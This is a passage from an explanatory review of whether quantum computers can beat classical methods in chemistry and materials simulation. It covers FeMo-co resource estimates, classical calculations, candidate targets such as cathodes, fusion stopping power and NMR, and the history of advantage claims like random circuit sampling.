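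VQE needs too many measurements. The energy is a sum of many terms, and the quantum computer estimates it by running the circuit repeatedly and averaging. If the sizes of the terms add up to 100 hartree, reaching chemical accuracy can take about four billion runs. At 10,000 runs a second, one energy estimate takes four and a half days, and an optimisation that needs a thousand estimates takes 12 years.

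The other obstacle is the barren plateau. In 2018 McClean and colleagues at Google showed that when a flexible circuit starts from random settings, changing a setting hardly alters the energy, and the effect shrinks exponentially as qubits are added. This happens because of the same concentration that makes the properties of a random state predictable. Simpler circuits can avoid the plateaus, but classical computers can often simulate those circuits. Castaldo and Reiher think such methods, which use short circuits, are very unlikely to give a practical advantage.

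Experimenters now mostly give the quantum computer a smaller job. In sample-based diagonalisation, it is used only to generate configurations that are likely to matter, and a classical computer finds the best state that can be built from them. IBM and the Japanese research institute RIKEN linked a quantum processor to the Fugaku supercomputer for one such calculation. The calculation modelled iron–sulfur molecules and used all of Fugaku's 7.6 million cores, according to Quantum Computing Report's *RIKEN and IBM Demonstrate Quantum-Centric Supercomputing at Scale*.

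A related simulation of 12,635 atoms made its team a finalist for the Gordon Bell Prize, a major supercomputing award, according to The Quantum Insider's *Cleveland Clinic, RIKEN and IBM Team Advance to Finals*. It modelled the protein trypsin in water with a smaller molecule attached. PostQuantum reports that the quantum processors used up to 94 qubits and that two supercomputers did most of the computation. The number of atoms is a poor guide to difficulty here because the electrons in most of a protein are weakly correlated.

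The important test of these methods is whether the quantum samples are better than configurations that a classical program would choose. *Transformer refined quantum sampling for strongly correlated electronic structure* reports a 2026 calculation in which a neural network improved quantum samples for a cluster with two iron atoms. The calculation took 563 hours on a powerful graphics processor. *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry* (Koh, Gratsea and colleagues, 2026) reports a classical calculation on a 20-orbital model of a two-iron cluster that took about 540 core-hours. A single processor core is much weaker than a graphics processor, so the classical calculation used far less computing power.

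Another approach uses a quantum computer to prepare a trial state that guides quantum Monte Carlo, a random simulation run on a classical computer. In *Accelerating Quantum-Classical Auxiliary-Field Quantum Monte Carlo with Shadow-Trained Neural Quantum States*, Provazza, Knitter and colleagues (2026) tried this at the quantum computer maker IonQ on a reaction with a nickel catalyst. Because of hardware noise, the usual data processing gave qualitatively wrong results. A neural network that allowed for the noise recovered the result expected from a noise-free trial state and cut the estimated classical computation by about 99 per cent. This improves the method but does not show that the trial state needed a quantum computer.

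Phase estimation has only run on toy problems. *Split-Evolution Quantum Phase Estimation for Particle-Conserving Hamiltonians* (Rowe, Gaggioli and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on a Quantinuum machine using a four-qubit model of ethylene. Four qubits have 16 amplitudes, few enough to handle by hand.

### The FeMo-cofactor and the falling quantum estimates

Living things can't use nitrogen gas directly. Most of their nitrogen comes through nitrogenase, a bacterial enzyme that turns the gas into ammonia. The reaction happens at the FeMo-cofactor (FeMo-co), a cluster of seven iron atoms, one molybdenum, nine sulfurs and a carbon. Industry makes ammonia for fertiliser at high temperature and pressure, so chemists hope that understanding the enzyme could lead to a better process. Babbush and colleagues accept that nobody can be sure of this before seeing the simulation results.

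Researchers use two models of FeMo-co. Markus Reiher and colleagues proposed one with 54 orbitals in 2017. *The electronic complexity of the ground-state of the FeMo cofactor of nitrogenase* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduced a more realistic one with 76 orbitals and 113 electrons. The paper also showed that ordinary computers could solve the 54-orbital model, so most later argument is about the larger one.

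The 2017 proposal needed on the order of 10¹⁴ T gates for the 54-orbital model. By 2021 a team led by Google had reduced the requirement for FeMo-co to about four million physical qubits and four days. Most of the reduction came from more compact representations of the electrons' energies, which leave less data to load during the calculation. The table shows later estimates for one calculation.

| Machine | Model | Physical qubits | Running time |
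|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary superconducting qubits, 2025 | 54 orbitals | 3.2 million | 2.7 hours |
| Ordinary superconducting qubits, 2025 | 76 orbitals | 4.5 million | 8.6 hours |
| Cat qubits, October 2026 | 54 orbitals | 6,808 | 23.6 hours |
| Cat qubits, October 2026 | 76 orbitals | 7,462 | 3.3 days |
| Trapped ions, November 2026 | 76 orbitals | 15.7 million | 1.4 days |

The 2025 figures come from Guang Hao Low and colleagues at Google. *Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits for efficient quantum phase estimation* (2026) reproduces them closely and describes a way to cut the number of Toffoli gates by another 10 to 14 per cent. The trapped-ion figure is from Koh and colleagues, who included the extra ions needed to connect separate parts of the machine.

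The cat-qubit estimates come from the French company Alice & Bob. In *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits*, Kroell, Jacinto and colleagues (2026) assumed superconducting circuits that store 0 and 1 in two states of an oscillating electromagnetic field. Putting more energy into the field makes bit flips (a 0 turning into a 1) exponentially rarer, while sign errors increase only gradually. Error correction then has to handle only sign errors, which takes far fewer qubits.

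The low qubit count assumes that bit flips are rare enough to ignore, which requires a rate of about one in 10¹⁶. At one in 10¹¹, the estimate for the 54-orbital model rises from 6,808 to about 12,000 qubits, which is still a small fraction of the number of ordinary superconducting qubits it would need.

Kroell and colleagues have a stake in finding uses for quantum computers, but they write that they use FeMo-co as a standard test for comparing machine designs, not as a demonstration of quantum advantage. Their reason is that a classical calculation reached the 76-orbital model first.

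### The classical calculation of January 2026

*Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimated the ground-state energy of the 76-orbital model. The team's senior member, Garnet Chan of Caltech, is a central figure in the debate over quantum advantage, according to Quanta Magazine's *Key Chemistry Question Answered, No Quantum Computer Required* (2026). The calculation relied on the idea that FeMo-co has many low-energy states, each fairly simple. The hard part is finding the lowest one.

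Each iron atom in FeMo-co acts like a small magnet that points up or down. In the low-energy states, three of the seven irons point the opposite way from the other four, which gives 35 patterns. The irons also share their electrons unevenly, and the extra electrons can occupy different orbitals. Together these choices give 78,750 plausible starting configurations.

Zhai and colleagues ran a quick calculation from each of the 78,750 candidates and kept the 24 best for each magnetic pattern, or 840 in all. They ranked these with coupled cluster, allowing moves of one or two electrons, and passed 12 to 24 per pattern to a more accurate version that also allows moves of three. Only three candidates went on to the most accurate calculations, which also allowed moves of four electrons.

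They also let spin-up and spin-down electrons have different orbitals. This breaks a symmetry of the exact ground state, but the team argues that the resulting error is less than 1 kcal/mol. Each state became much closer to a single configuration, and DMRG gave much better energies at the same bond dimension.

The team then estimated the final energy in two ways. They ran DMRG at increasing bond dimensions and fitted a curve to predict the energy it would converge to. They also extended coupled cluster to moves of four electrons and used a smaller molecule with two irons to estimate the effect of larger moves. The methods have different weaknesses, entanglement for DMRG and a poor starting configuration for coupled cluster. The two estimates differed by about 0.6 kcal/mol.

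Averaging gives an uncertainty of 0.31 kcal/mol. The team also gives a more cautious range of ±1.25 kcal/mol, because no theory guarantees that the extrapolations are right. At least two magnetic patterns have the same energy within that error.

The DMRG calculations behind the extrapolation took 2.8 million core-hours, or about 12 days on 10,000 processor cores. The team converted this to 46 seconds on the Frontier supercomputer, assuming the program could use all of Frontier at full speed. Real programs rarely come close to that, so the core-hours are a more useful figure.

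### Whether the extrapolation is good enough

The team's proven upper bound on the ground-state energy is much weaker than its estimate. A DMRG energy can't be lower than the true one, and the best DMRG energy was 8.76 kcal/mol above the estimated ground-state energy. The estimate relies on extrapolation to cover that gap, which is several times chemical accuracy.

Avoiding it would take a bond dimension of about 393,000, compared with the 18,000 the team used. They estimate this would take 4.1 billion core-hours, or 22.9 hours on an ideal Frontier supercomputer. The comparable estimate for a quantum computer is 8.6 hours per run. On this strictest comparison, the quantum computer could still be faster, but by less than a factor of three before counting repeated runs, and both times are hypothetical.

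Later work supports parts of the classical result and shows why the extrapolation needs checking:

- Koh and colleagues tried a different classical method, which builds up a list of the most important configurations. Their FeMo-co calculation was still about 32 kcal/mol short of converging after nearly 600 core-days. Depending on which curve they fitted, their estimates of the work left to do varied about 17-fold.
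- *Spin-adapted neural network backflow for symmetry-preserving simulations of strongly correlated electrons* describes an April 2026 study of the same model with neural networks. One of them reached a low energy but described the magnetic structure badly, so a good energy alone does not prove that a calculation has found the right state.
- *Can phaseless auxiliary-field quantum Monte Carlo with broken symmetry trials describe iron-sulfur clusters?* reports a test from May 2026 in which quantum Monte Carlo energies seemed to get worse as the trial state got better. The method therefore can't yet act as an independent referee.
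- At a supercomputing conference in November, Honghui Shang and colleagues reported another classical FeMo-co calculation, which ran for 1.75 hours on 1,280 nodes. Koh and colleagues work this out as about 1.4 million core-hours.

Two different methods agree, which makes a large error unlikely, and the cautious range of ±1.25 kcal/mol seems a fair estimate of the accuracy achieved. An independent calculation that reached the same energy without extrapolation would confirm the result.

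Weeks earlier, in December 2025, Babbush and colleagues had written that no classical method had solved FeMo-co to "the accuracy needed for definitive chemical insight". The January result removes the most common reason for this claim, because the energy of the 76-orbital model was the standard target for quantum computers. But the claim could still be true of the real cofactor, because the model leaves out most of the orbitals and the movement of the surrounding protein.

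Zhai and colleagues also studied a model with 404 orbitals, using a less accurate method. The two lowest-energy magnetic patterns were about 1.6 kcal/mol apart, but the method's ranking was uncertain by about 5 kcal/mol, so the true pattern is still unknown. Solving the 76-orbital model exactly on a quantum computer would not settle the question either.

Calculating the energy of the resting cofactor is also only a first step. Chemists want to know how the cluster binds nitrogen and passes electrons to it, which requires calculations on many structures. Zhai and colleagues suggest that fairly simple classical methods may be enough for this, provided that the competing states are ranked correctly for each structure.

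### Whether the advantage could be exponential

Lee and colleagues examined the common claim that quantum computers have an exponential advantage for ground-state energies. The team included Chan and Ryan Babbush, so they were not outside sceptics. They pointed out that the claim holds only if two conditions are met for the same molecules: the resources needed by the best classical methods must grow exponentially with the size of the molecule, and a quantum computer must be able to prepare a good starting state without exponential resources.

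Lee and colleagues found no sign of exponential growth in the computing time of the classical methods they tested. The time for coupled-cluster calculations on chains of 20 to 120 carbon atoms grew almost in proportion to the chain's length. The time for tensor-network calculations on a simple model of a three-dimensional magnet also grew almost in proportion to the magnet's size, up to 1,000 sites, with a nearly constant error per site. These examples are simpler than a real metal cluster. Lee and colleagues also note that computing requirements can grow slowly in theory and still be too high in practice.

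Preparing the starting state can be hard for a quantum computer too. Suppose a material consists of 100 separate pieces and the starting state has a weight of 90 per cent in each. The weight for the whole is then 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. If the weight in each piece were 99.99 per cent, the weight for the whole would be 99 per cent, but a classical program that can achieve this has nearly solved the problem. Lee and colleagues found that, for a cluster with two iron atoms, the energy error shrank along with the error in the state.

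A quantum computer can also start with an easier problem and slowly change it into the real one. For a simplified two-iron cluster, the estimated time for this process varied by a factor of 100 million, depending on the easier problem chosen. The estimate was shorter than the one for phase estimation only when the easier problem included the interactions among 20 of the 24 qubits.

Chan repeated the argument after the FeMo-co result, in *The FeMo-cofactor and classical and quantum computing* (Quantum Frontiers, 2026). If a classical program supplies the starting state, a quantum computer can have an exponential advantage only for molecules where a good first guess is easy to find but exponentially hard to improve. He knows of no convincing evidence that such molecules exist.

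FeMo-co fits this view, because the choice of orbitals that made the quantum calculation practical also made the classical one possible. Zhai and colleagues' orbitals produced a single configuration with an overlap of about 0.45, which would give a phase-estimation run at least a 20 per cent chance of finding a state within about 1 kcal/mol of the lowest-energy state.

Babbush and colleagues reply that the right test is how long each molecule takes, not scaling, because real molecules have a fixed size. They add that the type of tensor network behind some of the optimistic classical arguments has never worked on a molecule, because it takes too much computation. This is a reasonable objection, and Lee and colleagues also leave room for a useful speedup that is less than exponential. But the objection means supporters of quantum computing have to make the case for each molecule separately,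 against the best classical calculation available at the time.

The other argument for quantum computers is that phase estimation, with enough qubits and time, can measure an energy to any chosen precision within the given set of orbitals. Classical methods for hard molecules usually give no such guarantee. For example, Koh and colleagues rechecked published DMRG energies for models of the enzyme cytochrome P450 and found one that was too high by 31.8 mHa, about 20 kcal/mol.

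The P450 calculation appeared to have converged. When Koh and colleagues repeated it, the energy was changing by only about two billionths of a hartree per pass, but the program was stuck in the wrong state. A better starting point led to the lower energy even at a small bond dimension, so the problem was easier than it had seemed.

Phase estimation would not automatically have caught the mistake. Koh and colleagues calculated that a starting state taken from the wrong DMRG solution had a weight of less than one in ten billion in the right one. A quantum computer given that state would almost always have returned a precise energy for the wrong level. Phase estimation guarantees the precision of the energy it reports, but the user still needs a good starting state to know that the energy is the lowest.

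### Which molecules remain credible targets

Google's review lists several molecules for which researchers have estimated the quantum computing resources required. Koh and colleagues' calculations now let us compare some of these estimates with classical methods.

| Target | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Classical results by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruthenium catalyst that converts carbon dioxide, 56 orbitals | 900 | 200 million | Converged in about 6 core-days |
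| Cytochrome P450, 58 orbitals | 1,200 | 500 million | About 8 kcal/mol from converging after 97 core-days |
| FeMo-co, 76 orbitals | 1,500 | 1 billion | Estimated to about chemical accuracy by extrapolation |
| Molecule with two linked molybdenum atoms, 70 orbitals | 4,100 | 3 trillion | DMRG comparison, but no settled answer |

The ruthenium catalyst is no longer a good target at this size, because a 16-core desktop could do the calculation overnight. One configuration has more than 80 per cent of the weight, so the molecule is not strongly correlated. Even a 100-orbital version took only 30 core-days, far less work than a 36-orbital iron–sulfur cluster. The number of orbitals is therefore a poor guide to whether a molecule needs a quantum computer.

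Cytochrome P450 is a stronger candidate. The reactive form of the enzyme, which attacks the drug, has several magnetic states with almost the same energy. The reaction can depend on which state is lowest, so small errors in the calculated energies matter. Koh and colleagues' largest P450 calculation has not converged, but they expect that finishing it would cost less on a classical computer than on a quantum one, even if a fault-tolerant quantum computer could be rented for the price of today's small ones.

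The best remaining targets for ground-state energies are probably clusters with several metal atoms that nobody has yet studied as carefully as FeMo-co. Castaldo and Reiher mention the manganese cluster that plants use to split water and the iron clusters in enzymes that make hydrogen. These are candidates because they are hard for classical methods, but that doesn't prove they will stay hard. FeMo-co was a candidate for the same reason until January 2026.

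Chemical dynamics, the way electrons and atoms move after a disturbance such as a flash of light, may suit quantum computers better. Babbush and colleagues estimate that modeling how certain solar-cell molecules split the energy of absorbed light needs 154 logical qubits and three million Toffoli gates per run, though a useful answer takes many runs. Other cases are much larger, such as a reaction between ammonia and boron trifluoride, which they estimate needs 2 × 10¹⁵ Toffoli gates. At 10 microseconds per gate, that would take more than 600 years. Lee and colleagues warn that classical shortcuts may work for dynamics, because heavy atoms often move almost as classical objects do.

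Castaldo and Reiher think the search for a few very hard molecules is too narrow. A chemist usually answers a question with many calculations, most of them on ordinary molecules, so the two want quantum computers that can run such calculations routinely and compete with CCSD(T) on speed. That is a much harder standard than beating DMRG on one enzyme. They also expect quantum computers to supply accurate training data for machine-learning models of how atoms interact. A modest number of reliable energies could improve many fast classical calculations, but this would require a quantum computer only if existing classical methods can't supply energies of the same quality.

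## Materials and physics: from simplified models to real solids

Solids are often harder to simulate on classical computers than molecules, because their electrons can influence one another over longer distances. Babbush and colleagues therefore think promising targets are far more common among solids. But for the same reason, a quantum computer has to simulate a large piece of the solid, which takes more qubits and gates. Physicists can greatly reduce both by simulating a simplified model, but the result then describes the model and not a particular material.

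### Models and engineering numbers

Three models come up repeatedly in lists of applications. Each one places particles on a grid of sites:

- **Ising model.** Each site holds a tiny magnet that points up or down. Neighbours affect each other, and a sideways field can flip them.
- **Heisenberg model.** The magnets can point in any direction.
- **Hubbard model.** Electrons hop between neighbouring sites, and two electrons on the same site repel each other.

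The Hubbard model explains why some materials that ought to conduct electricity don't. If the repulsion between electrons is weak, they move freely. If it is strong and there is one electron per site, an electron needs a lot of energy to hop to another site, so the material insulates.

Simplified models are good for questions about types of behaviour. In an example from Babbush and colleagues, a physicist can use one to ask what kind of added atom might improve conductivity, but a chemist working on a battery needs a calculation of the real solid to find out whether one particular atom raises it by 1 per cent or 3 per cent.

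A real solid takes much more work to simulate than a simplified model because its energy has many more terms. A Hubbard model on a square grid of 64 sites has about 300 terms, one for each possible hop and one for each site's repulsion. In a real solid, every pair of electrons interacts, and a program needs a number for every set of four orbitals. With 58 orbitals there are about 11 million sets, although symmetry makes many of the numbers equal or zero. Engineering also requires answers with small errors, which makes phase estimation slower.

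The same jump occurs within a single model in particle physics. *Blueprint for DOE Quantum Supercomputing* (Bennink, Blume-Kohout and colleagues, 2026), a plan for the US Department of Energy, describes simulations of the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. On a 10 × 10 grid with one qubit per cell, the simulation needs 100 logical qubits and 3.2 million T gates. A more faithful version with five qubits per cell needs 500 logical qubits and 470 billion T gates. Both versions still leave out quarks and the third dimension of space.

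### How to simulate change over time

Phase estimation uses many short simulated time steps to measure an energy. A quantum computer can also use such steps to show how a system changes. This is usually called time evolution, and the standard method, Trotterisation, works one term at a time:

1. Put the qubits in the system's starting state.
2. Apply the effect of each term in the energy for a very short time. In the Ising model, this means one small operation for each neighbouring pair and one for each site.
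3. Repeat step 2 until the short times add up to the time of interest.
4. Measure the property you want, such as the magnetisation.

In nature all the terms act at once, so applying them in turn causes an error. Similarly, if you give a book a quarter turn around its spine and then a quarter turn around its bottom edge, it ends up facing a different way than if you make the turns in the opposite order. With one-degree turns, the order hardly matters. In the simulation, halving the time step roughly halves the error, or cuts it to about a quarter if the terms are applied in a symmetric order.

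A common test is a quench, in which the system starts in a simple state and physicists suddenly change the conditions and watch what happens. Google's table of estimates gives 160 logical qubits and a million Toffoli gates for one run of a quench on a 64-site Hubbard model. At 10 microseconds per gate, a run takes 10 seconds. An average accurate to about 1 per cent takes roughly 10,000 runs, or 28 hours.

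### Why dynamics is the strongest case

Classical methods do well on many ground states because those states have limited entanglement. After a quench, entanglement typically keeps growing. If it grows by one bit per unit of time across a cut through the system, a tensor network has to double its bond dimension with each unit, and each doubling takes about eight times the work. Simulating ten more units of time then makes the tensor network calculation about a billion times longer, while the quantum calculation becomes only about ten times longer.

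A quench's starting state is also easier to prepare. It can have one electron on every second site, which takes a handful of gates, whereas a ground state can take longer to prepare than to measure. Bothe, Schoepf and Blunt (2026), in *Fault-tolerant resource estimation for ground-state preparation via Lindblad simulation*, studied draining energy from a 36-site Hubbard model as contact with a cold object would. One unit of this evolution takes about 770 million T gates, hundreds of times as many gates as a whole run of the 64-site quench.

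Babbush and colleagues also point out that modern technology rests on a century of work on systems in equilibrium, which classical methods often handle. Behaviour far from equilibrium is much less explored. They hope simulations could eventually help design materials that superconduct only while a laser drives them, though they call this speculative.

Even here, a quantum advantage is not guaranteed. A system left alone for long enough usually becomes predictable through concentration, so the useful period starts when entanglement has become large and ends when concentration sets in. Classical shortcuts may work even during that period, as they did for the chaotic model in the November 2026 result on random systems. Kammerlander and colleagues still put most quantum simulation, including dynamics, at Stage I. Their only simulation entry at Stage II is a measure of how a disturbance spreads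 through a system, which Google has tested on random circuits.

### From a model to a cathode

The table compares four targets from Google's review. Times marked with an asterisk assume that Toffoli gates run one after another, at 10 microseconds each. The other times come from the review.

| Target | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubbard quench, 64 sites | 160 | 1 million | not given | 10 seconds per run* |
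| Uniform electron gas, 64 electrons | 132 | 40 million | 300,000 | 4 hours |
| Lithium nickel oxide cathode, orbital encoding | 80,000 | 1 trillion | 90 million | 9 months |
| Same cathode, electron-by-electron encoding | 1,400 | 100 trillion | not given | 32 years* |
| Stopping power for fusion fuel | 6,200 | 1,000 trillion | not given | about 300 years* |

The uniform electron gas is a model of a solid that replaces the atoms with an even spread of positive charge. It is useful because density functional theory, the standard method for calculating the properties of materials, relies on its energies. Classical computers have calculated those energies by random sampling since 1980, so a quantum computer would mostly refine them.

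The cathode needs far more computation because the simulation has to include the atoms of a real crystal. *Fault-tolerant simulation of the electronic structure using Projector Augmented-Waves and Bloch orbitals* (Bhardwaj, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems that molecules largely avoid. An electron's wave varies sharply near each nucleus but can also spread over many repeats of the crystal, so no simple set of orbitals describes it well. A computer also has to represent an endless crystal by a finite piece, which must be large enough that enlarging it further no longer changes the result. Doubling the number of atoms in the piece multiplies the Toffoli count by about 11.

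The team from Los Alamos National Laboratory combined two earlier remedies in a method that treats the region near each nucleus separately and can replace some of the extra atoms with extra samples of the electrons' momentum. Doubling the number of samples multiplies the number of gates by only about eight. For diamond, the method needed roughly a tenth as many Toffoli gates as earlier work. Diamond is a test case that classical methods handle well, and the team gave no estimate for a cathode.

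### Stopping power and fusion

The fusion proposal combines dynamics with a number that engineers use, the stopping power. In inertial fusion, a capsule of hydrogen fuel is squeezed until it burns. The reactions produce fast alpha particles (helium nuclei), and the burn continues only if these particles leave enough energy in the fuel. Stopping power is the rate at which the fuel slows them.

Rubin, Berry and colleagues (2023) explain in *Quantum computation of stopping power for inertial fusion target design* why stopping power is hard to determine. The compressed fuel is uneven and lasts only briefly, so measurements are rare. The best classical simulations let each electron respond only to an average of the others, and they still use hundreds of millions of processor-hours a year. Designers mostly use models that need much less computing, which they often have to check against other models.

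A quantum computer would simulate an alpha particle moving past 218 electrons and 216 protons, measure its energy after ten different lengths of time, and repeat each measurement 50 times. The rate of energy loss gives the stopping power.

The table's estimate of 300 years is out of date. It is based on a method from the original study that takes 1.4 × 10¹⁵ Toffoli gates. The study's other method takes 1.2 × 10¹⁴, or about 38 years. In November 2026, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues reduced this further in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, using teams of Google's AI agents that had to give a computer-checkable proof that each program was correct.

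The reduction came mainly from a physical limit that the earlier program ignored. At most two electrons, one of each spin, can occupy the same point, but the earlier program allowed for many. This increased the number of steps, which depends on the total strength of the interactions the program has to allow for. The agents switched to a grid of positions, where the program could use the limit, and the number of steps fell by a factor of 12.8, though each step uses about 1.4 times as many T gates.

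The new program needs 4,338 logical qubits and an average of 106 billion T gates for each of the 500 runs. If four T gates are counted as one Toffoli gate and each Toffoli takes 10 microseconds, the whole calculation takes about four years. If each T gate took 10 microseconds instead, the calculation would take 17 years. The runs are independent, so several machines could share them.

This would give the stopping power for one fuel density and one particle speed, while fusion codes need it across a wide range of conditions. A realistic aim is therefore a few reference values that help designers decide which less compute-intensive model to trust. That could change which capsule they build, and experiments can't easily supply these values. But Rubin and colleagues describe stopping power as one of many inputs. *Post-Moore Technologies for Plasma Simulation* (2026) lists others, such as how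 well the fuel absorbs radiation.

### High-temperature superconductors

Cuprates are copper-based materials that carry current without resistance at much higher temperatures than ordinary superconductors, though still far below freezing. Physicists disagree about why. The Hubbard model has several of the same phases as cuprates, and Bennink and colleagues write that classical supercomputers can't simulate it at the size and accuracy needed to settle the question.

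They suggest simulating a small cluster exactly on a quantum computer while a classical computer approximates its surroundings, with the two exchanging results until they agree. They say classical computers can handle at most a cluster of four sites, with eight more representing the surroundings. A 6 × 6 cluster would need 200 to 300 logical qubits and about 100 million resource-intensive gates. At 10 microseconds per gate, each run would take 17 minutes. Experimenters could test the predictions on certain metal compounds that behave much like the model when sheets of them are stacked with a slight twist between layers.

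The estimates are also falling. *Compiling the 2D Fermi-Hubbard ground-state energy estimation algorithm* (2026) roughly halves the previous lowest Toffoli count for a 20 × 20 grid. *End-to-End Optimization of Partial Fault Tolerance in Neutral-Atom Arrays* (2026) argues that simulating Hubbard dynamics beyond the reach of classical computers may not require full error correction, if statistical methods compensate for the remaining errors.

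The weakness is the step from the model to a material. If the Hubbard model superconducts under the right conditions, theorists will know that hopping and repulsion are enough for superconductivity, and if it doesn't, they will look for a missing ingredient. Either result would be important physics, but a cable maker still wouldn't know which compound to try. Babbush and colleagues make a similar point about simulation for "discovery", arguing that it is easier to find a calculation that classical computers can't do than to know what people would learn from it. A calculation on an actual cuprate would face the problems of real solids. Bhardwaj and colleagues use a cuprate as their example of a material that needs both a large cell and many momentum samples.

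### Battery cathodes

The lithium nickel oxide estimate is for the energy of one arrangement of atoms. To find out which of two arrangements is more stable, a company would need two calculations, which would together take 18 months on a machine with 90 million physical qubits. The company can make and test sample cells much sooner, so a calculation like this would be worth running only if it explained something that tests could not.

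Spectra are a better target. Lithium-excess cathodes store more charge than ordinary ones, but their structure degrades with use. Researchers study the damage with X-rays and need simulations to work out which structure produced the observed spectrum. Fomichev, Hejazi and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating X-ray absorption spectroscopy of battery materials on a quantum computer*, point out that X-ray absorption is very local, so simulating a small cluster of atoms is enough. According to Google's table, simulating a cluster with 18 orbitals would need 100 logical qubits and 500 billion Toffoli gates, including repeated runs, and take about two months.

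Fomichev, Casares and colleagues (2025) have since improved the method in *Fast simulations of X-ray absorption spectroscopy for battery materials*. In *Quantum algorithm for simulating resonant inelastic X-ray scattering in battery materials*, Loaiza, Kunitsa and colleagues (2026) estimate that simulating a related kind of spectrum would take about two days, with 414 logical qubits and 20 billion Toffoli gates. Their cluster is a pair of oxygen atoms attached to a manganese atom, which some researchers think forms as the cathode degrades. A match between the simulated and measured spectra would support that idea and give developers a reason to look for ways to stop oxygen atoms pairing up.

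This calculation may not need a quantum computer. Loaiza and colleagues describe their 20-orbital cluster as challenging for classical methods, but a classical program has already found the ground state of an iron cluster with the same number of orbitals. Computing a spectrum is harder because it involves many excited states, so a fair test would run the best classical spectrum methods on Loaiza's cluster.

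### Catalysts

Most industrial catalysts are solids whose surfaces speed up reactions. Babbush and colleagues consider them better targets for quantum computers than molecules, because their properties often follow more directly from how the electrons behave. Their table includes one example, a nickel and palladium oxide catalyst, for which calculating a single energy would take 200 million physical qubits and three months. A reaction barrier requires two such energies, or about six months. At that rate, chemists choosing between 50 candidate surfaces would learn more by making them than by calculating their barriers.

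Simulating molecular catalysts takes far fewer quantum resources, but classical computers can also simulate more of them. *Enabling Chemically Accurate Quantum Phase Estimation in the Early Fault-Tolerant Regime* (2026) estimates that one model of a ruthenium catalyst would take about 24,500 physical qubits and half an hour. But a desktop computer can already handle the larger ruthenium model that Koh and colleagues tested.

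Companies are already working on both kinds of problem. Slashdot's *Quantum Computing's First Real-world Payoff May Come In Energy Solutions* (2026), which summarises a CNBC report, describes a project by the software company Phasecraft, the materials company Johnson Matthey and others to find catalysts that use less iridium, a scarce metal important in hydrogen production. The article describes partnerships and goals but names no catalyst that came out of them.

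A more ambitious idea is to have the quantum computer search for the material itself. *Quantum Material Generation via Coherent Hamiltonian Search* (2026) estimates how long this would take in several cases. Given only the ingredients of lithium hydride, a simple salt, the search would find the salt's well-known crystal structure after about 10¹⁴ successive Toffoli layers, or 32 years at 10 microseconds per layer. For a candidate ceramic for producing fusion fuel, it would need about 10¹⁹ layers, or three million years.

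### Magnetic resonance spectra

Chemists use nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) to decide which of several possible structures they have made. They place the molecules in a strong magnetic field and record the frequencies at which the nuclei respond. Comparing this measured spectrum with a simulated one for each candidate can show which structure is correct, so the simulation informs a clear decision and its answer is easy to check.

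The problem also suits a quantum computer because each nuclear spin maps onto one qubit. According to *What is a good use case for quantum computers?* (2025), an exact classical simulation of N spins has to store 2²ᴺ numbers, or about a trillion for 20 spins. *Large circuit execution for NMR spectroscopy simulation on NISQ quantum hardware* (2025) puts the limit for a full simulation at about 20 spins. In Google's table, one run with 32 spins needs 100 logical qubits and 30 million Toffoli gates, and takes about five minutes.

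Chemists rarely need an exact simulation of a nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum. In a liquid sample in a strong magnet, each nucleus is affected mainly by a few others, so a program can split the molecule into overlapping clusters and simulate them separately. *Can a Quantum Computer Simulate Nuclear Magnetic Resonance Spectra* (2025) tested a solver of this kind, whose running time grows in proportion to the number of spins. It worked well for typical experiments and somewhat beyond them. Even the paper that proposes NMR as a good use for quantum computers includes a spectrum of a 50-spin molecule from a cluster solver.

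*Large-scale NMR simulation on a trapped-ion quantum computer* (2026) describes the conditions for a practical advantage as still under debate. It treats ordinary liquid samples in strong magnets as a benchmark, because classical results for them are reliable. The remaining candidates for an advantage are samples in which many nuclei affect one another strongly, which happens more in weak magnets because the nuclei's frequencies are closer together. A chemist with a confusing spectrum from a weak magnet can often use a stronger one instead, so a quantum computer would be useful mainly when that isn't possible.

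## Demonstrations on existing machines and how they have held up

On paper, the strongest case for a quantum computer is simulating how a quantum system changes over time. Several companies say their noisy machines already do this, or a related sampling task, better than any classical computer can. Specialists in classical simulation have tried to match most of these claims. They took several years to overtake Google's 2019 claim and only a few weeks to answer one IBM made in July 2026.

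### Five checks for an advantage claim

1. **Which classical methods did the team try?** A headline such as "10,000 years" is the estimated running time of one program, and a better program may exist.
2. **Who ran them?** A team that built a quantum experiment seldom tunes the competing method as hard as the people who invented it. A claim is stronger if outside specialists have tried to match it and failed.
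3. **How accurate was each side?** A noisy machine makes errors, so a classical program only has to do as well as the machine did.
4. **Can anyone check the output?** If not, nobody can tell which side is right when two methods disagree.
5. **Does anyone need the answer?** A task can be very hard for classical computers and still be useless.

### Random circuit sampling

To run this test, experimenters pick a random circuit made of layers of one-qubit gates and gates between pairs of qubits. They run it up to a million times, each time measuring every qubit and recording the string of 0s and 1s. Interference makes some strings several times more likely than others, in a pattern that depends on every gate. The task is to produce strings with the right frequencies.

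The usual score is the linear cross-entropy benchmark. For each string the machine outputs, a classical computer calculates the probability that a perfect machine would produce it. The score is the average of these probabilities, multiplied by the number of possible strings, minus one. A perfect machine scores about 1, and strings chosen by coin flips score about 0. A score in between roughly equals the fidelity, which measures how close the machine's quantum state is to the ideal one. You can think of fidelity as the share of runs without errors.

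In 2019 Google's 53-qubit Sycamore chip produced a million samples in 200 seconds. Google estimated that a supercomputer would need 10,000 years to do the same. The classical task was easier than it sounds, because Sycamore's samples scored only about 0.002, the same as 2,000 perfect samples mixed with 998,000 random strings. Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026) recount what followed in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*. IBM researchers soon estimated that a different method would take about two and a half days. Other groups then did the calculation, first in days on a small cluster of graphics processors (GPUs), later in hours and minutes. Finally, a group with 1,432 GPUs produced better samples than Google's in less time.

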